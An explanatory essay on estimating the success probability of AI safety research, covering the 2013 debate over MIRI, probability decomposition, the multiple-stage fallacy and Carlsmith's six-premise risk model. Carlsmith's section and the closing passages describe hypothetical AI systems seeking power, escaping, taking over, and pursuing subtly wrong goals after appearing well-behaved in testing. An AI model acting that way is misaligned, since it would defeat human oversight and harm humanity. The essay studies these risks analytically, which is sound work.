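# How likely is an AI safety research programme to succeed? The separate questions behind one estimate, and where experts differ on them

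## The 2013 question: how likely was a small institute to make AI safe?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. People deciding whether to fund it or work on it have to judge how likely a given research programme is to succeed, and some state that judgement as a single probability. One public argument over such an estimate began in 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, with Peter Hurford's *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013). Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research charity in California, had argued that the institute had a "medium" probability of success. Hurford asked what the estimate was based on and what would count as success.

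Nobody in the long thread produced a calculation. Carl Shulman, a MIRI researcher, wrote that estimates varied within the institute and that Yudkowsky had published many of his arguments but no detailed explanation of his figure. Yudkowsky answered that success most obviously meant building a safe and very powerful AI, though he would not think the effort wasted if others picked up MIRI's work later. Much of what is worth reading in the thread is the argument that followed between the two. Shulman was glad that MIRI existed but thought "medium" was a big overestimate, and to defend both views he had to explain what the estimate depended on.

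### The institute and its plan

MIRI, until recently called the Singularity Institute, had split its time between research, training in rational thinking and an annual conference. In April 2013 it announced that it would concentrate on research, mainly on the mathematics of safe, self-improving AI (MIRI 2013). Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, called the change a "relaunch" in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, and he later defended the choice in Hurford's thread.

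The plan divided the open problems into two groups. Some were philosophical, such as how to extrapolate human values, and so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely. Others were already mathematical. MIRI's usual example was the "Löbian obstacle", which concerns an AI that will rewrite itself only after proving that the new version reasons soundly. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system of any real strength cannot prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true. Such an AI therefore cannot approve a successor that relies on the same proof system, and its self-improvement stalls. Much of the appeal of such problems was that a mathematician could start on one without holding any view about the future of AI.

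The effort Hurford was asking about was tiny. MIRI planned to work on these problems through small, cheap workshops. Four people attended the first, in November 2012, and produced a new probabilistic logic that partly gets round Tarski's theorem of 1936. That theorem shows that a rich enough formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Twelve people attended the second workshop. MIRI expected later ones to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each, and it had not decided whether to hire any new mathematicians. MIRI's *2013 in Review* later reported about as much public research on the problem in that year as in all earlier years combined, with two hires expected in the first half of 2014.

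Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of this work, and he was writing up the open problems for outside mathematicians. Shulman's job for 2013 was to study how AI and related technologies would develop and which actions taken then would help, which MIRI called strategic research. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, took part but was not on the staff.

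Muehlhauser wrote that he favoured mathematics partly because it attracted very able researchers, some of whom then turned to the strategic questions. Many of the best people, he said, lost interest without a concrete problem to work on. He also thought that trying the research would show how hard it was. If he was right, the workshops could be useful even if none of their results were ever used in a working AI.

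### AGI, Friendly AI and alignment

Everyone in the thread used a few terms without defining them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a process that might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. An AI good at AI research would improve itself or design a better successor, the successor would do the same work faster, and capability would increase rapidly.

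People in the debate called the good outcome "Friendly AI", which MIRI's plan defined as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values". "Stably" means that the values survive each round of self-improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which Hurford said he had read, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had argued that such an AI was needed. In a passage quoted in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, they argue that human preferences may be extraordinarily hard to specify. If so, self-improving AI may do harm unless somebody first works out how to give it a stable and desirable utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes by how good they are.

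A "Friendly AI" was a machine that somebody had to build, and Yudkowsky's plan, as Shulman described it, was for the safety team to build AGI itself, before anyone else did. That is much harder than finding results that other developers can use, which is one reason the estimate drew so much criticism.

Shulman thought that "Friendliness just sounds silly" and had begun to write of the "AI control problem", a phrase that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was using in a forthcoming book. Wei Dai objected that a person could have perfect control of an AI and still do terrible things with it. He also thought that "control" made the problem sound like engineering, which could be solved with money and steady improvement, when he believed most of the difficulty was philosophical. The disagreement about the name was therefore partly about how hard the problem was and who could solve it.

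"Alignment" replaced both names. Nate Soares, who later succeeded Muehlhauser, recalled in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies* that MIRI asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell for ideas and chose what Soares believed was Russell's suggestion. In the LessWrong thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a commenter who asked Russell about this reports that he denied coining the term. MIRI's drafts switched to "aligned AI" in the autumn of 2014. Another LessWrong thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, dates the term's wider spread to 2018, when a widely read newsletter and a new research forum adopted it. Today it means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, whoever those makers are.

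### What "medium" meant

The word "medium" makes little sense without an older puzzle. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magical powers to kill an astronomical number of people. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But under a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability, you should pay, and that is badly wrong. If the chance that the threat is real is one in a trillion and the stranger names a quadrillion victims, the expected loss from refusing is a thousand lives, against five dollars. Lowering the probability doesn't help for long, because the stranger can always name a bigger number, and a few symbols are enough to write one far too large for any ordinary doubt to cancel.

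Yudkowsky's instinct was to keep the five dollars and question the rule, but it is harder to explain why. One response is to give claims of enormous impact such a low probability that multiplying the two still gives a small number. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, pointed out that someone who reasons this way would have to keep disbelieving the stranger even after watching him work a miracle in the sky. A later forum post, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that penalising large claims will not rule out every long-shot gamble.

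This mattered for MIRI because, if AI could decide the whole future of humanity, almost any chance of improving the outcome, however slight, seems to justify a donation. That is an uncomfortable argument for a charity to make, since it works equally well for any other charity that claims large enough stakes. Yudkowsky (2013) refused to use it. He wrote in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* that people who stake their lives on odds of 1 in 10,000, however large the prize, will almost certainly fail. He thought nobody needed to accept such odds, since some efforts to reduce the risk of catastrophe had "medium-sized" probabilities of working. One reader summarised his position in the comments as treating 10% and 1% as ordinary probabilities, but not 1 in 10,000.

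The same post tells a story about the physicist Enrico Fermi, who dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, said he meant ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi had made the figure up, and would have made up a smaller one had he foreseen Rabi's reply. This is a fair warning about sceptical estimates, and it applies equally to hopeful ones.

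He also clarified that the test applies to a whole route to a good outcome, not to a single donation, which will always add only a very small probability of success. For example, if a hypothetical programme costs $10 million and has a 1% chance of success, each $1,000 adds one chance in a million on average. Giving that $1,000 is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because the programme as a whole has a respectable chance.

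Hurford's question came up again in October 2016, when MIRI took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Soares said that, as he understood it, "medium" had meant odds too large to ignore, unlike those of winning a lottery. In that context 1% or 10% was medium, though he was happy to call the same figures small in other contexts. He put MIRI's chance of ensuring that the first AGI designs would be easy to align at higher than 1%, and said that the odds were not stellar.

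If that is what "medium" meant, some of the 2013 dispute was about vocabulary. Shulman used 10% as his test figure for "medium", and he thought MIRI had reduced the risk by less than that. Someone who put the chance at 3% could have agreed with him and still called it medium in Soares's sense. But a range from 1% to 10% or more is not much use to someone choosing between charities, as Hurford was.

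### Why donors wanted a number

Hurford belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where their money and time will do the most good. Shulman had just spent a month in England among donors of this kind, and he listed what they were weighing against MIRI:

- groups that build up the movement itself, such as the careers charity 80,000 Hours
- the global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, partly to help GiveWell grow while it and others studied which causes mattered most
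- new staff for that kind of research
- the other work of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford
- a fund that would invest the money and wait for better opportunities

Yudkowsky had been treating the question as an irritating distraction. When Shulman explained that real donors faced this choice, Yudkowsky said it now seemed to him a completely different sort of discussion.

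Earlier in the thread, Shulman had argued that MIRI was asking people for money they could spend elsewhere. It therefore owed them either an argument for each input to its estimate, such as when AI would arrive and how competent other institutions were, or an extraordinary reason to trust its judgement. Yudkowsky replied that donors did not need an absolute figure and only had to ask which project was more likely to lead to an acceptable outcome. Ranking two options does take only a comparison, but this doesn't save donors much work. To judge whether MIRI is a better choice than a fund that waits ten years, they need a view on whether AI will arrive within those ten years and on who else will be working on safety by then, both of which an absolute estimate also requires.

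A donor could reject "medium" and still give. Shulman was emphatic that a 10% chance of averting an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) is far higher than a project needs to deserve funding. The world's annual output was about $80 trillion, and he put total wealth, counting people's skills, in the quadrillions, so a tenth is worth at least trillions by either measure. For comparison, he noted that governments had spent over $100 million on the danger of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which is about 1 in 100 million per year. Even if that money removed a whole century of the risk, it bought a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world. At the same price, a 10% chance would be worth $10 trillion.

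Shulman noted that most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will not invent one, yet funding them is still sensible. By the same reasoning, if a 10% chance of success is worth trillions, a minute fraction of 1% could justify a charity with a budget like MIRI's, provided the estimate is honest and no other use of the money does better. Both conditions are hard to meet. An honest figure that low would also fall below the threshold Yudkowsky himself had set for rejecting long shots.

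### The questions inside the estimate

Late in the thread Shulman set out why he and Yudkowsky remained so far apart. There were, he wrote, "many distinct issues going into the estimation of a probability of your success", and the two of them disagreed on a good many. He also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's answers nearly all pointed towards a larger role for Yudkowsky. His list, put as questions, runs:

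- How hard is AGI to build?
- How hard is Friendly AI?
- How competent are ordinary AI researchers and the institutions that govern them?
- How productive is a small MIRI team?
- How productive is the rest of the world?
- Will there be signs that AI is close?
- How will people react to those signs?

Shulman ended the list with "and others". He had named several earlier in the thread: how fast AI would advance once it became powerful, whether MIRI's line of research was useful, whether other solutions were feasible, and how much of the same work other researchers would eventually do for their own reasons.

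## How one estimate of success divides into separate questions

In principle, someone could answer each of Shulman's questions with a number and combine the numbers into one estimate. The arithmetic is simple, but there are a few well-known ways to get it wrong. The estimate also requires a definition of "success", and the people arguing in 2013 meant at least four different things by the word.

### What counted as success

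Yudkowsky deliberately chose a demanding main definition of success, that MIRI would build a Friendly AI itself. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* he called it dangerous to organise around anything less, because people who see their job as lecturing others rarely face the hardest problems themselves. He relaxed this definition in an October 2013 conversation with outside critics, published by MIRI (2014). Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, asked whether MIRI should plan to build its own Friendly AI or produce results for anyone to use. Yudkowsky said that the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement", but that the builders would need far more concern for safety than existing AI projects showed, and from the start. He had never had much hope of handing results to a project that was already about to destroy the world.

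Yudkowsky's fallback, that other people might reuse MIRI's work, defines success more loosely. A commenter called Kawoomba proposed a still looser definition, under which MIRI would have been valuable even if all it did was get people like Bill Gates, or Peter Norvig of Google, to take up the problem a couple of years sooner.

Shulman wanted to know MIRI's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with MIRI and what would have happened without it. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 30% without MIRI and 28% with it, MIRI's impact is two percentage points. This measure excludes anything that other people would have done anyway. The impact can also be negative. One of the "drag factors" that Shulman thought lowered MIRI's expected impact was the possibility that its research would speed up AI and so do harm.

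The loosest definition of success is that humanity survives. One supporter put MIRI's chance of success at "about 10 percent", and another commenter noticed that this figure came from a prediction about whether humanity would still exist in a hundred years. Humanity might survive because superhuman AI is too hard to build, or because someone else makes it safe, and MIRI would deserve no credit in either case.

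People who agree about the world can still give very different numbers, depending on which of these definitions they use. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 60% chance of coming through the arrival of AGI. She sees a 10% chance that whoever builds safe AI will use MIRI's results, and a 1% chance that the builder will be MIRI. In four out of five cases where somebody uses MIRI's results, she expects humanity would have been fine without them, so she puts the chance that MIRI makes the difference at 2%. If you ask her for MIRI's probability of success, she can honestly answer 60%, 10%, 2% or 1%.

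An estimate can also seem more hopeful than it is if readers overlook its condition. A commenter called Furcas thought catastrophe likely, but put the chance that MIRI would prove valuable, given a good future, at more than 10% and "maybe 50%". If a good future has only a one in ten chance, the 50% figure implies a 5% chance that the future is good and MIRI proves valuable.

Donors who want to know what their money will change need Shulman's measure, so the examples below use it.

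### Multiplying the answers

The chain rule of probability combines the answers to several questions when all of them have to come out a certain way. For three events it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B assuming that A is true. Multiplying it by P(A) gives the exact probability that both are true, whether or not the events influence one another. To use this rule for a series of questions, you have to answer each one assuming that the answer to every earlier question was "yes".

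For a programme like MIRI's to avert a catastrophe, four things must be true. AGI must arrive while the work is relevant, not next year or long after the work has been forgotten. Without the work, AGI must lead to catastrophe. The team must solve the problem in time, and whoever builds AGI must use the solution. For illustration, the table gives invented answers from a supporter of the programme and a sceptic.

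| Question, assuming "yes" to those above | Supporter | Sceptic | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AGI arrive when the work is relevant? | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 18% |
| Does catastrophe follow without it? | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 29% |
| Does the team solve the problem in time? | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 38% |
| Do the builders of AGI use the solution? | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 15% |
| All four | 10% | 0.09% | 112 | 100% |

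The supporter's estimate is 112 times the sceptic's, although the two differ by at most a factor of six on any single question. The last column shows each question's share of the gap. Because the ratios multiply to 112, their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 112, so each question's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 112. The team's ability has the largest share, at 1.79 divided by 4.72, or 38%. The other 62% comes from questions about the rest of the world.

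If the sceptic accepts the supporter's answers on everything except the team, the sceptic's estimate rises from 0.09% to 1.7%, and the gap between their estimates falls from 112-fold to sixfold. Shulman similarly said that if he adopted Yudkowsky's view on every factual question except MIRI's productivity, there would be "much less of a gap" between them.

In the reverse experiment, the sceptic in the table concedes everything about the team's ability but nothing else. The estimate rises only to 0.54%, which still leaves a nineteenfold gap. Yet much of the 2013 thread was about Yudkowsky's personal abilities, and whether his record showed that he could do things others thought impossible. His best example was a very popular Harry Potter story that helped MIRI recruit Mathematical Olympiad medallists. Shulman told him that even being as productive as von Neumann or Einstein would not make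 success very likely.

A product as high as 10% needs fairly favourable answers to every question. The answers have to average 56% if there are four questions and 72% if there are seven (using the geometric mean, which suits multiplication). This is why Shulman thought that uncertainty about the separate answers counted disproportionately against an estimate of 10%.

One commenter in the thread came close to showing this kind of working. They put the chance of a rapid intelligence explosion at 10% to 20%, expected MIRI's early research to be mostly obsolete without one, and gave MIRI "maybe around 5%" for a big direct impact. These figures are consistent only if everything else that has to go right, including the research itself, has a combined chance of 25% to 50%. Writing out the factors reveals this number, which is high for a handful of people and some workshops, and which the commenter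 never stated or argued for.

### When the answers share a cause

People who multiply probabilities often forget that each one should assume the earlier steps have succeeded, and the error can be large. Suppose three things must all go right and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all three go right is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But suppose all three depend on whether AI develops slowly, which has a 50% chance, and are otherwise independent. If it does, each has an 80% chance of going right, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three go right is 51.2% if AI develops slowly and 0.8% if it doesn't. The average of these is 26%, about twice the first answer.

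The chain rule also gives 26% if each probability takes the earlier successes into account. The first thing has a 50% chance of going right. If it does, the probability of a slow world rises from 50% to 80%, which gives the second a 68% chance. If that goes right too, the third has a 76% chance, and 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76 ≈ 0.26.

A shared cause can also make the true probability lower than the one obtained by multiplying the two averages. In the MIRI example, a very hard problem makes catastrophe more likely if nobody has the team's work, but it also makes the team less likely to succeed. Suppose the problem has a 50% chance of being hard, in which case the chance of catastrophe without the team's work is 80% and the team's chance of solving it is 20%. If the problem is easier, the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the team's chance of solving it is 80%. Both probabilities average 50%, so multiplying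 the averages gives 25%. The true figure is 16%, because the product is 80% times 20% whether the problem is hard or not.

Shulman used an argument of this kind in 2013. He reasoned that if a few dozen people could make AI safe within decades, a large part of the AI field could do it much faster once it started trying. So the easier the problem is, the less MIRI is needed. A supporter who thinks both that the danger is high and that MIRI is likely to succeed therefore has to describe a problem that MIRI would solve but others would not. Such problems may exist, for example where most people are not careful enough or are working on the wrong thing, but they are a narrower set of cases than the two estimates suggest separately.

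### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky distrusts this way of estimating. He coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probability estimates for them that are too low. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the idea, breaks the error into three parts.

The first mistake is to use plain probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones. Knowing the rule only partly helps, because it is hard to imagine how much you would have changed your mind if several surprising things had already happened. Second, people forget that some of the listed stages may be unnecessary because there are other ways to reach the outcome. Third, most people prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so each new stage lowers the total. If you never go above 80% for any stage, ten stages bring any outcome down to about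 11% or less. For an event whose true probability is 90%, the ten answers would have to average about 99%, which looks very overconfident to anyone who has read about overconfidence. A motivated sceptic can also lower the estimate by adding more stages.

Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages, starting with a "free-for-all" and ending with a possible struggle at the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four stages, and betting markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. Silver's original figures for the two remaining stages would have given him 25%. A candidate who survives four stages is probably much stronger than he first looked, and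 Silver's figures for the last two had not allowed for this. The last stage was also not really a requirement, since the convention struggle never happened.

The example is weaker than it looks. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and the wiki article accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable at the time. But *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes Silver's later judgement that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. On that view, the 2% produced by the six stages was five to eight times too small. That is a bad error, though a careful forecaster would still have bet against Trump. Silver also explained that the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model, as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

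Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should estimate this way and called it "a doomed methodology". His other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on the chances of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016) replied to the charges one by one in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*.

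He wrote that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had said. He had left out alternative routes because he could see only one main path from freezing to revival, which was to scan the brain and run it as a simulation. He put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1%. He agreed that spurious stages were a danger, and admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" failures that they added up to 75%, which he had since fixed. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work, had set a threshold before doing the sum, and would have signed up if the answer had passed it. He conceded that it is hard to put yourself in the position of someone who has watched the earlier stages succeed, and thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

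Kaufman also pointed out that two examples cannot show whether a method generally helps or hurts. Businesses routinely use this one to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something. They estimate each step and multiply the estimates, and he thinks they do much better than people who guess the total.

That is a good defence of multiplication, but it helps less with AI. A business can count how many visitors click and how many of those pay, so it has data for each step, already conditional on the step before. We have no comparable data on civilisations building AGI. The figures in an AI estimate are judgements, and a judgement about the fourth step is open to all the distortions Yudkowsky described. Kaufman does show that a forecaster can correct for these distortions one at a time. Guessing the total directly doesn't avoid them, because the forecaster still has some idea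 of what has to happen, even if it isn't written down.

### Lists of alternative routes

A conjunctive model, in which an outcome requires all of several things, can make anything look unlikely if the list of requirements is long. The opposite fallacy is possible with a disjunctive model, in which any one of several routes is enough, because a long list of routes can make anything look likely.

Suppose somebody lists ten ways for a thing to happen and gives each a modest-looking 5%. Adding them gives 50%, but that is correct only if no two of the routes can happen together. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. The larger problem is that 5% may be too high, because people are as reluctant to write 0.5% as 99.5%. If the accurate figure for each route is 1%, the total is at most 10%. Kaufman gives a small example of the same inconsistency. A person who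 puts the chance of war at 50%, and also the chance of war with Russia and the chance of war with China at 50% each, has contradicted himself unless the two wars would always come together.

Shared causes also matter when any one of three things would be enough. If each has an independent 50% chance, the outcome is 87.5% likely. In the earlier example, where all three depend on whether AI develops slowly, this falls to 74% because they tend to fail together.

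In 2013 both sides made disjunctive arguments, in which any one of several possibilities would be enough. Shulman listed many ways the world might avoid catastrophe without MIRI. For example, developers could restrain early AI systems and test copies of them, the wider field could mobilise as AI came closer, or governments could cooperate better. The list is a good reason to doubt that catastrophe is nearly certain without MIRI, but several items need time and would probably fail together if AI advanced very suddenly.

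Yudkowsky argued that success would come by a route nobody had foreseen. He imagined a future in which MIRI had succeeded through "avenue X" and Shulman was still pointing out, correctly, that avenue Y would never have worked. He said that only people who had stayed with the problem would have been there to find X. If he is right, multiplying probabilities for MIRI's 2013 plan underestimates MIRI's chances, because the result covers only Y. Any real research programme has some chance of succeeding by an unforeseen route, but that chance is very hard to estimate, and every other organisation competing for the same donation can claim the same.

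### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind in AI safety is of the probability of catastrophe, which is one of the factors in the success estimate for MIRI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith asked how likely AI systems were to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the question into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

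The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. In the table, a "misaligned" system is one that would seek power in ways its makers did not intend because something is wrong with its objectives.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given those above | Running product |
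|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
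| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith left a 20% chance that the incentives would not be strong, because collections of specialised tools might do the work instead. He found the third premise the hardest to judge. Full alignment looks very difficult because current methods select systems by how they behave and give nobody direct control over their objectives. But he thought that testing would reveal many problems before deployment, and that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a great deal. On the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to give warning but doubted that the least careful developers would heed them. He gave the fifth premise 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

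The same numbers also give a disjunctive model of safety, in which the world avoids this catastrophe if any one premise fails. Of the 95 percentage points of safety, 35 come from the chance that such systems won't be feasible by 2070, 13 from the chance that incentives will be weak, and 31 from the chance that alignment won't be much harder than the alternative. The remaining premises supply about 16. For a reader who is sure that the systems will be feasible by 2070, those 35 points disappear and the estimate of catastrophe rises to about 8%.

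Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, cited Yudkowsky and Kaufman on it, and raised three worries of his own. He might have failed to imagine properly what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. The total might depend on how many premises he chose. And the conclusion could be true even if a premise were false, for instance if someone built dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He fully accepted this last point, so the product of his probabilities was a lower bound for catastrophes of this type, and he would have added perhaps one or two percentage points for the routes it left out.

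He defended the method by arguing that reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide how many conditions it depends on, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions. He also tested the result by rewriting the argument. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, again gives about 5%. So does a version that uses the probability, at each step, that things will be fine.

These checks are rather weak evidence, as Carlsmith acknowledged. He was used to thinking in six premises and had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so a different estimate from the short version would have been surprising. A better test would be to give the two versions to people who had seen neither.

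He had two broader doubts, both from what he called the "outside view", or judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out. The first was that detailed pictures of the future like this one are generally wrong. The second was that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it. These doubts are reasons for a lower figure, while the worries about multiplying are mostly reasons for a higher one.

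In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, at least double the original. Dividing an estimate into separate questions lets other people see which answers changed the total, but the note doesn't give new figures for the six premises, so readers can't tell which ones he revised.

### Averages and ranges

Carlsmith multiplied six point estimates, but he was not sure of any of them. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

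An alternative is to give each factor a range of possible values and carry that range through the multiplication. Take three factors, each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. Each averages 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. There are eight equally likely combinations. The one with all three factors at 90% gives a product of 73%, the three with one factor at 10% give 8%, the three with two factors at 10% give 0.9%, and the one with all three at 10% gives 0.1%. These products still average 12.5%, but half of them are below 1%, and the product is high only when every factor is high.

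*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by a philanthropic fund, applies this to Carlsmith's model. It draws on a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. Respondents gave a probability for each step, assuming that somebody eventually builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an AI out of human control. Using the spread of answers instead of the averages gives a headline figure of 1.6%, and implies that the risk in our world is more likely than not below 3%.

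The two results are compatible because they are answers to different questions. Someone placing a bet or deciding on a donation needs the average. In the example with three factors, the chance of the outcome is 12.5%, even though most combinations are nearly safe. The 1.6% is closer to describing a typical world. It also depends on treating the uncertainties as largely separate. If the three factors in the example are always high together or low together, the average rises from 12.5% to 36.5%.

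The survey also provides a rare, if rough, test of the multiple-stage fallacy, because respondents estimated the total directly as well as the steps. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from the steps. Among the experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Working in stages lowered the result by a fifth to a quarter. Yudkowsky predicted an effect in this direction, but it was much smaller than in Silver's forecast.

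Even that difference may not result from a fallacy. The 18.7% was calculated by averaging people's estimates for each step and multiplying the averages, but people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others. If that was true of these respondents, the average of each person's own product would be higher than 18.7%, and their direct answers could be closer to those products than the comparison suggests. The sample was also small, and respondents understood some of the questions differently, including what "alignment" meant.

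For a programme like MIRI's, an average success probability of 10% could mean about one chance in ten in every plausible world. It could also mean that the work is nearly useless in most worlds and very likely to succeed in a few. A donation today has the same value in both cases, but in the second it is worth paying a lot to find out which kind of world this is. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* recommends that funders do this, and identifies the probability that alignment is easy as the best early way to tell a low-risk world from a high-risk one.

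## The case for a small team working directly on the problem

Yudkowsky argued for MIRI without a model of this kind, and he didn't want one. His case combined several claims about AI research with a rule for deciding what to do when nobody can calculate the odds. Shulman disputed most of the claims and distrusted the rule.

### Neglected work that takes a long time

In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Yudkowsky wrote that his estimate depended above all on accepting the world as it appeared, with nobody else doing this work or caring enough to start. One more person adds very little to a crowd pulling on a rope, he wrote, "but this is not a well-tugged rope". He argued that if Friendly AI were an ordinary mathematical problem, everyone would expect workshops and salaries to produce some progress. In his view, people doubted this only because the problem was important,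 which does not make it harder.

This is a good argument that MIRI would make progress. Newcomers usually struggle with important problems because able people have already tried everything easy, but here almost nobody had tried anything. Furcas, the commenter who thought catastrophe likely, replied that progress would not be enough, because MIRI was racing against people with the easier task of building an AI that works whether or not it is safe. Getting 80% of the way to a safe design would be useless if the others finished first.

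Another commenter, roystgnr, pointed out that the problem's neglect is excellent evidence that nobody else will solve it before MIRI does, but no evidence that anybody will solve it in time. Engineers rarely wait for proofs, and at the time the world's economy depended on encryption that nobody had proved secure. The first provably correct C compiler had only recently appeared.

Yudkowsky's answer to the race was to start early, because he thought the work was "highly serial". In serial work, each step depends on the result of the one before, whereas many people can do parallel work at once. Suppose an unsafe AGI takes 3,000 person-years of parallel work, and a safe one also needs ten insights, each of which takes three years and depends on the last. A field of 100 people can build the unsafe AGI in 30 years, and a field of 1,000 can do it in three, but the ten insights take at least 30 years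 however many people work on them. So if the field is going to grow, somebody has to start on the insights long before it does.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, used this difference to argue that slower growth would probably be good news. Deep insight seemed to him necessary for keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself, which may depend on properties of the whole system, and for giving it the right goals to begin with. He put the odds that such problems would slow safe AI down more than unsafe AI at only 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, and called this the main weak point of his argument. A reply, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, objects that growth should make work in any one area less parallel, which would help the slower project.

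The claim that AI safety research is more serial than AI research has received little defence. In *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, someone who finds the claim intuitive asks where Yudkowsky argued for it. The answers cite Yudkowsky's post on economic growth and an interview in which Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked on the probabilistic logic from MIRI's first workshop, appears to reject the claim.

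Even if the work is serial, starting at once may not be the best plan. Shulman asked Yudkowsky whether he would rather have had ten smart people trying to build Friendly AI from 1960 to 1980, or a billion dollars, a large movement, better forecasting institutions and several research teams, all starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both, which avoids the question. The question is hard for him because an early start only helps if the early steps are the right ones, and ten people in 1960 would have had very little idea what kind of machine they were trying to make safe.

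### Why safety had to come first

A small team could hope to win such a race only if safe AI required more care than labour, and Yudkowsky thought it did. He did not believe Friendly AI was an enormous job like Cyc, a project to write out common sense by hand as separate facts. He thought mainstream researchers were good at building "huge straightforward things" and would do that kind of job better than MIRI. But he expected them to fall into one of Friendly AI's many fatal traps, because they cared about safety ten to a hundred times less than the problem required.

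In the October 2013 conversation that MIRI published, he explained why nobody could add the care later. People who design for safety first know where they can afford to relax. For example, they don't need to care how a component finds its proofs, as long as the proofs are valid and the component can't escape and take over the rest of the system. People who first assemble a powerful system from whatever works have no such plan, and may find that nothing in the design keeps the system's goals fixed when it changes its own code. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, where engineers need guarantees about behaviour and choose a different architecture to get them. He expected the fastest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs.

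Yudkowsky also distrusted testing. If a system behaves well 10,000 times, that is strong evidence about the next trial under the same conditions, but becoming superintelligent changes the conditions. He imagined an AI that aims to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do so only by making people happy, so its programmers conclude that it wants people to be happy. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it does that instead. An AI can notice that its beliefs are false because they lead to bad predictions, but nothing in the world corrects it if its goals are slightly wrong.

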